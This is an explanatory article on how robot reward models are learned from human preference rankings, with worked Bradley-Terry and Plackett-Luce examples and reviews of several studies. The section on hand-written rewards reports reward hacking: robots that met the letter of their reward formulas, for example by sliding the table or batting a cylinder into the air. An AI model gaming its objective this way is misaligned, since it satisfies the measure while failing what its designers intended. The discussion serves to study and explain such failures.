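# Robot Reward Models Learned from Human Preference Rankings, and the Intent They Can and Cannot Capture

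## What is a reward model learned from human preferences?

A reward model is a function that takes a piece of robot behaviour and returns a number, higher for better behaviour. To learn a reward model from human preferences, engineers show people two or more robot actions, ask which they prefer, and adjust the function until its scores agree with the answers. The scores then guide the robot's training. The technique belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error against a numerical reward. Engineers use it for behaviour that people can recognise but cannot easily put into a formula or perform themselves.

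### Policies, trajectories and rewards

A robot's policy is the program that chooses its actions based on what it observes. Many times a second, the policy takes in camera images and joint positions and outputs a movement command. A trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions in one run from start to finish, whether recorded or only planned. A reward is a number for a single step, and the total over a trajectory measures how well that run went. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment supplies the rewards, as a video game does through its score, and a learning algorithm changes the policy to increase the total. A kitchen has no built-in score, so somebody has to decide what to reward.

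Engineers usually define a robot's reward by writing a formula for each task. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical formula as the distance to a target plus a condition for success, such as the bowl resting on the plate with the gripper open. The survey covers 114 newer methods that replace such formulas with a reusable evaluator built on large pretrained models. The name "reward model" now covers evaluators with different kinds of output. Some return the probability that a task succeeded, some a percentage of completion, and some a score that only orders executions from worse to better.

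The labels that say which example is better can also come from different sources: a person, a vision-language model (a model that takes images or video with text and answers in text or scores), or a rule, such as ranking later frames of a successful demonstration above earlier ones. A model trained on frame order learns from timing rather than from a person's wishes, so its good results are weak evidence of how well a model trained on human judgements captures what people want.

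### Why hand-written rewards fail

A reward formula can go wrong even when the goal is easy to state. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) describes two cases from earlier work. A simulated robot meant to slide a block across a table learned to slide the whole table, and a simulated car rewarded for high speed learned to spin in circles. Erdem Bıyık, then a graduate student at Stanford, described a third case in I-Connect007's *Stanford Researchers Teach Robots What Humans Want* (2019). He wanted a robot arm to grasp a cylinder and hold it up, so he wrote three conditions: the hand is closed, the object is above a certain height, and the hand is at the same height. The robot met all three by rolling the cylinder to the edge of the table, hitting it upward and making a fist next to it in the air. This is usually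 called reward hacking.

"Carry it carefully" is even harder to specify. A penalty on speed alone would still allow an arm to move slowly directly above a laptop. Adding a penalty on closeness to the laptop requires deciding how many extra seconds another ten centimetres of clearance is worth. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) simulates an arm that carries a cup of coffee near a laptop and a person. Its reward is a weighted sum of four measurable quantities, which are horizontal distance to the laptop, height above the table, horizontal distance to the person, and how upright the cup stays. An engineer can compute every term, but the weights depend on the preferences of the person who wants the coffee. The list also includes only the quantities its designer thought of.

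### Demonstrating, scoring, comparing

One alternative is to have the person show the robot what to do. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain the demonstration, while imitation learning copies the motion directly. But robot arms are awkward to steer because remote-control interfaces are noisy and many have fewer degrees of freedom than the arm, as Palan and colleagues point out. People may also demonstrate behavior they don't want from the robot. Earlier research found, for example, that people want autonomous cars to drive less aggressively than they themselves do. Demonstrations can also leave the goal unclear. In one test that I-Connect007 describes, people taught an arm to point at a spot on the ground while avoiding an obstacle and staying low. After 30 minutes of teaching, the arm had learned only to avoid the obstacle, and it pointed straight up.

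Another option is to ask people to score each run, but they struggle to keep their scale steady. A run that looked like an eight in the morning may look like a six after twenty better ones. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores, especially on tasks with continuous movement.

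To make a comparison, a person only has to watch and choose, so someone who could never steer the arm smoothly around a laptop can still see which of two trips was better. But Dorsa Sadigh, who led the Stanford work, said in Stanford News' *Stanford researchers teach robots what humans want* (2019) that each comparison gives at most one bit of information, while a demonstration gives far more information and far more noise. Her group therefore combined the two, using a demonstration to find the rough region in which the person's reward lies, then comparisons to locate it more precisely. They also asked people to rank the options, because knowing only a person's favourite doesn't show what they think of the rest.

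In the group's tests, about 80% of people preferred the resulting robot to one trained on demonstrations alone. The user study on a physical arm had 15 participants, so this is modest evidence. Some participants complained that they had to compare options that looked the same or differed in ways that seemed irrelevant to the task.

### The loop

Training with comparisons repeats a cycle of four steps. The details here come from Christiano and colleagues, whose version is still the template.

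1. The robot produces candidates. The current policy acts, and the system cuts its trajectories into short clips. At the very beginning the policy is random, so the first clips show aimless movement.
2. People compare the candidates. Raters saw two clips of one to two seconds each and marked one as better, both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare. An answer took three to five seconds.
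3. A model is fitted to the comparisons. The assumption is that the rater's choices follow some hidden reward: the clip with the higher hidden total wins, apart from mistakes. Training adjusts a neural network until its own totals predict the recorded choices. Because people slip even on easy pairs, the fit allowed for a 10% chance that an answer was random.
4. The policy improves against the model. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that the predicted reward rises. The model scores every step of this practice, with no person watching.

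The third step makes the method practical because human judgement is slow, and the reward model can score far more practice than people could watch. The raters gave feedback on less than 1% of the program's interactions with its environment. With 700 comparisons from people, the method nearly matched ordinary training on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. It also trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright, a behaviour for which no reward existed, using 900 comparisons that the researchers themselves supplied in under an hour. All these results come from simulation, and those with human raters on the standard robot tasks come from single runs.

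Collecting comparisons repeatedly matters because the reward model learns only from behaviour that people have compared. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start, the policy soon behaved in ways those comparisons did not cover. In the video game Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies.

A comparison can also reflect only what the rater perceives. The standard versions of these robot tasks penalise large torques, the turning forces in the joints. The researchers removed that penalty, reasoning that people watching a clip cannot see torque, so the penalty could not represent their preferences.

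### Two papers from 2017

Two 2017 papers established the forms of preference learning that the field still uses, but learning from comparisons, and its use on robots, began earlier. Christiano and colleagues trace work on learning from ratings and rankings back to 2011, and *Learning Dynamic Robot-to-Human Object Handover from Human Feedback* (2016) describes a robot that learned to hand objects to people from answers to questions such as whether a handover was better than the previous one.

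In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) aimed to learn a person's driving preferences without asking too many questions. Their system weights the reward functions the person might have by how likely each is. It then constructs two trajectories for the person to choose between, designed so that the answer will rule out as many of those functions as possible. In a driving simulation, this method learned the desired reward function faster than questions chosen without such planning. They also ran a user study.

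Christiano and colleagues instead let neural networks work from raw observations, without a hand-made list of relevant quantities. This required hundreds or thousands of quick judgements. This second form spread to chatbots. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how developers collect preferences between answers, train a reward model on them, and optimise the language model against it, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

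### How robots differ from chatbots

Unlike a chatbot's answer, which a reader can see in full on the page, a robot's behaviour is continuous. Between any two routes there is a third, and at every point along it the arm has a speed and a grip force that a viewer may not notice. The behaviour also takes time, so a rater has to watch it, and an early moment can matter more than the end. Because a robot touches things, its mistakes, such as spilling coffee into a keyboard, can't always be undone as easily as deleting a bad answer.

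The largest practical difference between training robots and training language models is how easily they can repeat a task. A language model can write four answers to the same question in seconds, each from an identical starting point. A physical arm has to make four separate attempts, which take up the robot and the time of someone who resets the objects between them. Christiano and colleagues ran their 2017 experiments on a computer, where practice was inexpensive. For the video games, they estimated the computing for a whole training run at about $25, comparable to the roughly $36 that 5,000 human comparisons would cost at the US minimum wage. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) judge that a standard algorithm that works well in simulation and for language models needs too many trial runs for real robots. They train instead on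 recorded runs, adding new ones in batches.

Other methods change this loop. *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* (2026) describes methods that skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly from preferred and rejected examples. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) keeps learned rewards but has the robot ask questions while it is running. The robot learns in advance how to act under many possible goals. During the run, it asks the person to choose between two next actions whenever it calculates that the answer is worth the interruption, and it does not need to pause for retraining.

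A person can compare planned or simulated trajectories instead of real trips, which is the sensible choice when the options are dangerous.

### A mug, a laptop and four trips

In this invented example, a robot arm carries a full mug of coffee to a table with a laptop on it. The person who ordered the coffee ranks four ways the arm could get there.

| Candidate | Route | Speed | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
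| A | around the laptop | slow | 1 |
| B | around the laptop | quick | 2 |
| C | over the laptop | slow | 3 |
| D | over the laptop | quick | 4 |

Nothing spills on any of the four trips, and the mug ends in the same place each time, so the camera's last image is the same for every trip.

The ranking shows that the person prefers the slower trip on either route. Since B ranks above C, it also shows that the route matters more to them than the speed, at least at these speeds. Neither preference concerns where the mug ends up, so the person's intent, meaning what they want from the robot, has to include more than the result. It helps to divide intent into three layers.

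The outcome is the state of the world when the robot has finished, such as the mug being on the table, upright and still full. The robot may not know even the intended outcome. In an experiment by Myers and colleagues, a robot arm had to move a cup to a spot that only the person knew, and it had to ask questions to find that spot.

The manner is how the robot brings the outcome about, including its route, speed, force, smoothness and order of steps. Torne and colleagues say a reward for laying a table should account for the arrangement of the cutlery, care with fragile plates, the comfort of people nearby (no knife pointed at them) and speed. Here, the arrangement of the cutlery belongs to the outcome and the rest to the manner. People often don't mention the manner they want, and may not show it either. Merker and colleagues illustrate their method with a user who teaches a robot to carry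 coffee and pays little attention to how close it passes to a person, although that distance matters to the task.

The reason is why the person prefers one manner to another. Whoever ranked trips A, B, C and D may have been afraid that coffee would spill on the keyboard or that the arm would hit the screen. Both fears produce the same ranking, but if the mug were empty, only someone worried about the arm would still mind the short way over the laptop.

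## How does a ranking of four robot actions become a reward?

The person ranked the mug trips in order, A then B then C then D, but a robot in training needs numbers. Engineers use a formula that takes a score for each trip and gives the probability that a person would rank the trips in that order. During training, they search for scores that make the recorded rankings likely.

### A single pair

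Take only trips A and B, with scores s(A) and s(B). Scores can be negative and probabilities can't, so the formula first raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which always gives a positive number. The usual notation for this is exp. The probability that the person prefers A is then A's share of the total:

P(A over B) = exp(s(A)) / (exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B)))

Dividing top and bottom by exp(s(A)) shows that only the difference between the scores matters:

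P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s(B) − s(A)))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. Two actions with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring action's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' Elo points estimates how likely one is to beat the other.

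The exponential follows from a simple model of how people differ, described in *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023), a paper on language models. Everyone shares a base score for each option, and each person adds a private random amount, drawn separately for every option from a lopsided bell curve called the Gumbel distribution. If people then pick the option with the highest sum, their choices follow exactly this formula.

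Engineers fit the scores by minimising a loss, a number that is large when the model gave a low probability to the person's answer. The loss for one answer is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. If the model gives A a 73% chance of being picked, the loss is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if they pick B. Each answer pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down, in proportion to the probability the model gave the opposite answer. An answer the model gave a 92% chance therefore changes the scores much less than one it gave a low chance.

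### Where the scores come from

A neural network with adjustable weights produces the scores. In the version by Christiano and colleagues, the network takes in one observation and one action and outputs a number for that step. A clip's score is the sum of these numbers. The same network scores every candidate, so it stores no separate score for trip A. Training can raise A's score only by changing the weights, which also changes the score of every other trip that the network represents similarly. A ranking of four trips can therefore affect the score of a fifth that nobody has ranked.

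Other reward models take different inputs. The network in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) takes one colour image of 300 by 300 pixels, while the one in *HALO* (Seneviratne, An and colleagues, 2025) takes a camera image and a candidate driving command. *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2026) first compresses a whole trajectory into a short list of numbers, then learns a weight for each. This is much like the weighted sum for the coffee-carrying arm, except that another network found the quantities.

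Adding up the rewards from each step assumes that a bad second counts the same at the start of a clip as at the end. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this treats the rater as indifferent to when things happen, and they suggest weighting moments differently as a reasonable alternative. The total also depends on the clip's length. If the slow trip A takes 40 steps and the quick trip B takes 20, and every step of both earns 0.05, A totals 2.0 and B totals 1.0, although no moment of A is better than any moment of B.

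### The ranking as repeated choice

The Plackett-Luce model extends the same idea to longer lists. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the person picks the best of the four trips, then the best of the remaining three, and so on. At each pick, the probability of choosing a trip is the exponential of its reward divided by the sum of the exponentials for all the trips still available. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) applies the model to people's rankings of robot trajectories, as do Dennler and colleagues.

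Suppose the network currently gives A a total of 2.0, B 1.0, C 0.5 and D −0.5. The exponentials of these totals are 7.39, 2.72, 1.65 and 0.61.

| Pick | Trips still available | Probability of this pick |
|---|---|---|
| A | A, B, C, D | 7.39 / 12.36 = 0.598 |
| B | B, C, D | 2.72 / 4.97 = 0.547 |
| C | C, D | 1.65 / 2.26 = 0.731 |
| D | D | 1 |

The probability of the whole ranking is 0.598 × 0.547 × 0.731 = 0.239, and the loss is 1.43. Four trips can be ranked in 24 orders, so a model that can't distinguish them gives each order a probability of 1/24, or 0.042, for a loss of 3.18. A network given only the last camera image of each mug trip could not improve on that loss.

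With two items, Plackett-Luce becomes Bradley-Terry. The first pick is a choice between A and B, and the second has only one candidate, so its probability is 1 and doesn't change the product. *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference* (2023) works through this step for a robot reward, then applies the pairwise formula to sequences of actions.

The scores in the example already put the four trips in the right order, but training would keep changing them because the loss also falls as the model becomes more confident in that order. The slope of the loss for each score gives an upward push of 0.40 for A and 0.23 for B, and a downward push of 0.20 for C and 0.44 for D.

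### Splitting the ranking into pairs

Many engineers split the ranking of four actions into the six pairs it implies and apply the Bradley-Terry loss to each pair, instead of using the Plackett-Luce formula.

| Pair | Lead | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.0 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| A over C | 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.201 |
| A over D | 2.5 | 0.924 | 0.079 |
| B over C | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.474 |
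| B over D | 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.201 |
| C over D | 1.0 | 0.731 | 0.313 |

The losses add up to 1.58. This isn't directly comparable to the 1.43 above, because a model that can't distinguish the trips has a total loss of 4.16 on the six pairs but 3.18 on the ranking.

Splitting the ranking into six pairs preserves the order, since the pairs are enough to rebuild the ranking. It also gives the right probability for each pair considered alone. If people rank as Plackett-Luce assumes, they place B above C 62% of the time, the same rate Bradley-Terry predicts.

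Splitting a ranking of four actions into six pairs loses the connection between the pairs. Six separate yes-or-no answers can combine in 64 ways, but 40 of those are circular, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, and a ranking can never produce them. A ranking of four therefore carries at most 4.6 bits of information, while the split treats it as six independent answers worth up to 6 bits. If a judge accidentally puts D first when it belongs last, the split also counts that one mistake as three independent errors, one for each pair that includes D.

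According to Katkuri and colleagues, *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) showed theoretically that the full ranking formula uses data more efficiently than independent pairs do, at least as the amount of data grows. But Katkuri and colleagues also cite Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), who found that splitting the same rankings into pairs can take less computation and work better in practice. The theoretical advantage also depends on people ranking the way Plackett-Luce assumes.

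### What the answers cannot settle

Adding 10 to all four totals doesn't change any of the probabilities above, because the formulas depend only on differences. So even unlimited rankings can't determine the zero point, as Myers and colleagues note in their 2021 paper. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by shifting the learned rewards to average zero and giving them a fixed spread before training the policy on them. A score of 0 doesn't mean a trip was acceptable, and a trip that scores 2.0 isn't twice as good as one that scores 1.0.

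This freedom applies to the totals. Adding a constant to the reward at every step is harmless only when the trajectories have equal length. In the earlier example, subtracting 0.1 from each step would change A's total from 2.0 to −2.0 and B's from 1.0 to −1.0, so B, the quick trip, would rank higher. Cutting clips to the same length avoids the problem. Dennler and colleagues scaled every robot handover to nine seconds, which also meant that participants could not express a preference for a shorter one.

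The scale of the scores is harder to interpret. Doubling all four raises the probability of the mug ranking from 0.24 to 0.52, and larger multiples raise it further. If a judge never contradicts the order, the formula sets no limit on the scores, and they grow until something else in the training stops them. Contradictions normally limit this growth. If people choose B over C 62 times in 100, the best fit puts B's score 0.5 above C's. If they choose B 90 times in 100, the difference is 2.2.

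The size of the gap between two actions' rewards reflects how consistently people choose one over the other, which is only loosely related to how much they care. A mild preference for the longer way around the laptop produces a large gap if the person notices it every time. The gap is small when someone feels strongly about speed but can barely see the difference in a short clip.

Engineers therefore have to assume how noisy the judges are. Christiano and colleagues assumed that judges answer at random 10% of the time, which changes the predicted probability from P to 0.9 × P + 0.05. If a judge mistakenly picks the option whose score is 5 points lower, the loss is 2.9 with this assumption and 5.0 without it, and a few losses of 5.0 could pull the scores closer together. Katkuri and colleagues limit the scale in the network's last operation, which squeezes each image's score into the range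 from −1 to 1. Two images can then differ by at most 2, which corresponds to 88% certainty in the plain formula. One of the measures of success that Dennler and colleagues chose, the angle between the learned weights and the true ones, ignores scale.

### Near-copies on the list

Both models assume that the odds between two trips don't depend on what else is on the list, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the mug example, the odds of A against B are 2.7 to 1 whether the person sees two trips or twenty. This assumption is convenient because it puts rankings of different groups on a common scale. *Follow the Winners* (de Vries, Lawrence and Dai, 2026), a paper on training language-model agents, relies on the same assumption to make rankings of small batches fit one overall order.

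The assumption fails when the list contains near-copies. *LESS is More* (2020) gives the example of a person choosing between two equally good paths to a goal, one on the left and one on the right. The formula predicts that the person goes left half the time. Adding two near-copies of the right path lowers that prediction to 25%, though neither the person nor the left path has changed. This happens because the formula draws a separate private random amount for each path, but someone who happens to like one right-hand path will also like its near-copies.

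Near-copies in a list can reverse a learned preference. Suppose 73% of people prefer the slow trip A to the quick trip B, and the list of four contains B and three near-copies of A. The people who prefer the slow trip split their first choices among the copies, so each copy gets about 24% and B gets 27%. A model trained only on first choices would score B higher. The table gives the lead each method would estimate with plenty of data, assuming that everyone ranks the copies next to each other and that the network gives them the same score.

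| Data and method | Estimated lead of A over B |
|---|---|
| A and B compared alone | 1.0 |
| Only the favourite of the four | −0.1 |
| Full ranking, Plackett-Luce | 1.5 |
| Full ranking, split into pairs | 1.0 |

Plackett-Luce gets the order right but exaggerates the lead. When someone who prefers the slow trip puts B last, the formula counts three lost picks, but when someone else puts B first, it counts only one win. Splitting the ranking into pairs gives the correct lead here because it compares each pair separately from the rest of the list. This advantage of splitting is missing from the efficiency argument.

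Xu and colleagues produced the reversal in an experiment with text. They took answers to a single question from two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and used GPT-4 to stand in for the human judges, set up so that about 70% of choices went to GPT-4's more informative answers. A reward model trained on pairs picked the preferred answer in around 70% of test cases. When each training question instead showed one GPT-3.5 answer and three from GPT-4, and the simulated judges marked only their favourite, accuracy fell below 50%, worse than guessing. By the arithmetic above, full rankings should be less vulnerable, but the experiment didn't test them.

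*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) also doubts that a person would judge copies of the same action independently. If Plackett-Luce were literally true, an experimenter could put two copies of A and two of B on one list and get two independent comparisons of A and B from a single ranking.

Robots easily produce near-copies by accident, because neighbouring frames of one recording look almost the same and a policy often repeats the same behaviour. Dennler and colleagues reduce the problem by grouping possible trajectories into clusters and showing one from the centre of each. In their study, 14 participants rated this version easier to use than one without clustering, at 5.5 against 4.9 on a scale from 0 to 8. They attribute the difference to people ranking similar trajectories less reliably.

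### Equal, or impossible to compare

Ranking four trips is different from choosing among the four answers that Christiano and colleagues allowed for a pair of clips: first, second, equal, or cannot compare. When the rater prefers one clip, that clip gets the full weight, and the loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. When the rater calls them equal, each clip gets half the weight, and the loss is the average of the losses for the two choices. This average is lowest when the scores match (0.69, against 0.81 when one clip leads by 1.0), so an "equal" answer pulls the scores together. If the rater can't compare the clips, the researchers leave the pair out of the training data.

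The distinction is useful because "equal" records a judgement about the behaviour, while "cannot compare" means the rater couldn't make one. The model should learn to give similar scores to two equally careful mug trips, but it should learn nothing from two clips in which something blocks the view of the mug. Christiano and colleagues found that ties still give the model significant information as long as they aren't too common.

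The basic Plackett-Luce model doesn't allow ties. Someone who finds actions B and C equally good still has to rank one above the other, and the model learns from that random choice. These choices average out over many rankings, but in a single ranking they look the same as real preferences.

### Lists against pairs in a simulated robot

Two of these robot studies learn rewards from rankings of exactly four actions, but people didn't rank the sets of four in either study. In Dennler and colleagues' first simulation, 100 simulated users each ranked 30 sets of four trajectories. The simulated users chose according to a Bradley-Terry model, so the results can't show whether people choose that way. The real participants ranked three trajectories at a time, to limit mental effort.

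The other study, *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (August 2026), compares lists with pairs directly. Katkuri and colleagues trained a simulated arm on three tasks: opening a drawer, closing a door and pressing a button. The labels came from GPT-5.6 Luna, a vision-language model, which ranked three, four or five single images from the robot's practice. Its instructions specified what to prefer, such as the image in which the drawer is farther open. The study therefore tells us much more about how to use a ranking than about whether a ranking can convey what a person wants.

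In each round of training, the robot made one new attempt and the VLM answered four questions about images drawn at random from all the practice so far. The researchers trained one set of reward models with the Plackett-Luce loss and another on the same kind of rankings split into pairs. They also tested two methods that show the VLM only two images at a time. In one, the VLM just picks the better image. In the other, an earlier method called RL-VLM-F, it writes an analysis first, which takes twice as many calls. The numbers below are average success rates at the end of training, from five runs with different random starting conditions and 20 test attempts per run.

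| Method | Open drawer | Close door | Press button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce, 3 images | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Plackett-Luce, 4 images | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Plackett-Luce, 5 images | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| Split into pairs, 3 images | 83% | 44% | 36% |
| Split into pairs, 4 images | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| Split into pairs, 5 images | 89% | 47% | 7% |
| Two images, one call | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| RL-VLM-F | 92% | 39% | 28% |
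| Oracle baseline | 86% | 100% | 88% |

The researchers fairly conclude that rankings are competitive with pairs, but the table gives little reason to prefer the Plackett-Luce loss. At the same list length, it beat the split in three of nine comparisons and lost the other six. Only one difference was statistically significant, 26% against 7% for pressing the button with five images (p = 0.045), and it was no longer significant after correction for nine comparisons (p = 0.405). Individual runs also varied widely. With four images, the five Plackett-Luce runs at closing the door ended at 50%, 10%, 100%, 80% and 0%.

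The claim that at least one list length did well on every task also needs some caution, because the best of three noisy results tends to look good next to a method with only one result. Averaged over the three lengths, Plackett-Luce reached 80%, 47% and 30% on the three tasks, and the split reached 85%, 48% and 29%.

The extra comparisons seem to have helped surprisingly little. Four rankings of four images imply 24 pairs per round, while the plain pairwise method got only four pairs from the same number of calls. Yet the pairwise method did slightly better on the drawer task and only moderately worse on the other two. Many of the 24 pairs may have added little, either because they followed from the others or because the images were too similar.

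A small follow-up suggests that the choice of images matters more than the choice of loss. With only one ranking of three images per round, training with Plackett-Luce gave a 27% success rate on the drawer task when the images were chosen at random, and 93% when the researchers picked images from different stages of the task. The follow-up covered only one task, with three runs per condition, but the gap is far larger than any between the two losses on that task.

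## Who compares the actions, and what are they shown?

The formulas above take the ranking as given, but it is a person's answer to a particular question about what the researchers showed them. A reward model can't learn from the label what the judge had no way of knowing, and the label doesn't record whether the judge was thinking about safety, speed or success.

Suppose the person who ordered the coffee watched each of the four mug trips from start to finish and then ranked them. If they were shown the trips another way, they would miss some of the differences they cared about.

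| Display | Around or over the laptop? | Slow or quick? |
|---|---|---|
| Last frame | hidden | hidden |
| Clip of one or two seconds | visible if the clip includes the laptop | visible if the arm is moving |
| Whole video | visible | visible |
| Path drawn on a photo | usually visible | hidden |
| Robot in the room | visible | visible |

Short clips save time, but the answer depends on where the clip starts. If two clips show only the last seconds of trips A and C, when the arm is lowering the mug, the right answer is "equal", even though the person ranks one full trip first and the other third.

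Someone in the same room as the robot can also hear it and notice how close it comes. Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025), in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, asked 25 people to design signals for Kuri, a small wheeled robot that helped them find things in a room. The participants could browse thousands of screen videos, sounds and head movements, up to a hundred at a time, and try the promising ones on the robot itself. The researchers used these choices to train a network to describe two behaviours a person had tried as more alike than one they had tried and one they had skipped. In a test with 42 new participants, these descriptions worked better for learning preferences than descriptions learned without human input. However, a person may try a behaviour, such as a siren sound, out of curiosity without approving of it.

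### "Which is better?" or "Which will succeed?"

All four mug trips end with a full mug on the table, so a judge asked which trips succeeded should rate them equally. A judge asked to predict which trip is most likely to succeed might even put D first, because a short, quick trip leaves less time for something to go wrong. Judges would give the order A, B, C, D only if asked which trip the person prefers.

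Li, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *HAMSTER*, had people rank four drawn paths for a robot's gripper. A VLM draws a rough path on a camera image, and a second model follows it, also using depth information. To test the VLM, they collected 48 pairs of an image and an instruction, such as opening the middle drawer or screwing in a light bulb, and had four systems each draw a path for every pair. Five robot-learning researchers who had not seen HAMSTER's paths before ranked the four from 1 (best) to 4 (worst) by which was "most likely to succeed". Each path was a line that ran from blue to red to show direction, with circles marking where the gripper would close and open.

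HAMSTER's paths had an average rank of 1.40, and those from a version trained without simulated robot data averaged 2.13. The other two systems used GPT-4o, a general-purpose VLM. Its paths averaged 3.41 when it wrote code to produce them and 3.47 when it listed the points directly. The judges could give paths the same rank. The four averages add up to 10.41, compared with 10 for ranks without ties, so the judges probably ranked some pairs of very poor paths 4 each.

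The researchers used rankings because many different paths can complete the same task, and measuring distance from a single reference path would penalise good alternatives. Robot-learning researchers are also sensible judges of what is likely to work. But the study evaluated path-drawing systems, and nobody trained a reward model on the rankings. A reward model trained on them would learn which paths experts expect to succeed, and these may not be the paths the drawer's owner wants.

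Li and colleagues acknowledge that a path on a photo also can't convey force or rotation, or show whether a point is above an object or behind it. On a photo of the mug and laptop, a path over the laptop and one behind it could look the same. When they analysed failures on the real robot, they found cases where the arm followed a correct path but grasped the object at a bad angle and let it slip.

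### From five yes-or-no questions to a ranking

In HALO, a method for teaching a robot to drive among people, annotators never rank anything. Seneviratne and colleagues calculate the ranking from simpler answers:

1. An annotator looks at a frame from the robot's camera and at the speed and turn that a human driver chose at that moment.
2. The annotator answers five questions. Can the robot turn left? Can it turn right? Can it slow down? Can it speed up? Is it in immediate danger or behaving badly? The same answers apply to the following frames until the annotator notices a change, such as a pedestrian entering the scene.
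3. The system chooses a reference action. This is the driver's own action unless the annotator reported danger or bad behaviour, in which case it is a correction, typically slower and with a sharp turn.
4. The system scores a grid of speeds and turns around the reference. Scores fall with distance from the reference, and they fall most steeply in directions the annotator ruled out.
5. Sorting the grid by score produces the ranking, and the reward model trains on it with the Plackett-Luce loss.

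For a speed v and a reference speed v*, the score in step 4 is exp(−|v − v*| / τ), divided by the sum of this expression over all speeds on the grid. The temperature τ controls how quickly the score falls as v moves away from v*. Turns are scored the same way, and the two scores are multiplied.

Suppose a driver is going straight at 0.6 metres per second, with pedestrians on the right. The annotator says the robot can turn left or slow down, but can't turn right or speed up. The grid has three speeds (0.4, 0.6 and 0.8) and three turns (0.4 radians per second to the left, none, and 0.4 to the right). If τ is 1 for turning left, 0.2 for slowing down, 0.1 for turning right and 0.05 for speeding up, four of the nine actions score as follows.

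| Action | Turn score × speed score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Straight on, same speed | 0.592 × 0.721 | 0.427 |
| Left, same speed | 0.397 × 0.721 | 0.286 |
| Straight on, slower | 0.592 × 0.265 | 0.157 |
| Right, same speed | 0.011 × 0.721 | 0.008 |

Turning left ranks above slowing down entirely because of the choice of τ; the annotator never said it was better. Raising τ from 0.2 to 0.6 for slowing down would swap the two actions. HALO's rankings therefore mostly reflect how close an action is to what the driver did, adjusted for what the annotator considered possible. The question "Can the robot turn left?" is about feasibility, so a yes does not mean that anyone wants the robot to turn left.

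The published method also has an unclear step, in which a final factor multiplies all the scores in a scene. The factor is positive in a safe scene, which preserves the order, but negative in a dangerous one, which would reverse the order and put the correction last. Yet Seneviratne and colleagues state that the reference action always ranks highest, so the printed formula can't be the whole procedure.

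The driver may also have known things that the camera didn't show. In one image, the driver turns sharply left, possibly into oncoming traffic. The researchers suggest that the driver may have seen an approaching person or a clearer path outside the frame. The ranking still puts the driver's action first unless the annotator objects, so the reward model is trained to score that action highest from an image that doesn't show why the driver chose it.

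To score an action, the reward model projects the robot's predicted path onto the camera image and gives more weight to the parts along that path. The researchers used these scores to train a driving policy from recorded data, and separately as an extra term in a conventional route planner. They tested a wheeled robot ten times in each of three places. The table shows how often it reached the goal without a collision.

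| Method | Crosswalk | Low light | Hallway with glass walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on HALO's reward | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Same training, hand-written reward | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| Planner with HALO's reward | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| Planner with laser scanner | 80% | 100% | 0% |

The first two rows are the most useful comparison because they differ only in the reward, and the learned reward clearly did better. The planner with a laser scanner matched HALO's best policy at the crosswalk and beat it by one run in low light, but failed in the hallway because the laser didn't detect the glass. HALO's results also depended heavily on the training algorithm. With a different one, its success rates were only 10%, 70% and 10%.

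The researchers also measured how closely the robot followed a human driver's route, but they don't report asking pedestrians which robot they would rather walk past. The robot sometimes avoided an obstacle, then turned back into it once the obstacle had left the camera's view.

### Ratings and interventions

Someone comparing two terrible mug trips can call them equal but can't say that both are terrible. Ratings allow this because the person watches one run at a time and rates it, for example as bad, neutral or good. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) introduces R4, a method that turns such ratings into rankings. With four rating classes, R4 takes one run from each class to form a ranking of four runs. The reward model predicts a total reward for each run, and a smooth version of sorting turns these totals into ranks. The loss is the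 average squared difference between the predicted ranks and the ratings.

Suppose a person rates trips D, C, B and A as 0, 1, 2 and 3. If the reward model swaps B and C, both are off by one rank, so the loss is (0 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.5.

A few ratings can produce many comparisons. If someone rates 100 trips and 25 fall into each of the four classes, those ratings put 3,750 pairs in order. But R4's loss uses only the order of the classes, so the reward model learns only that a trip was worse than those in higher classes, not that it was bad in any absolute sense.

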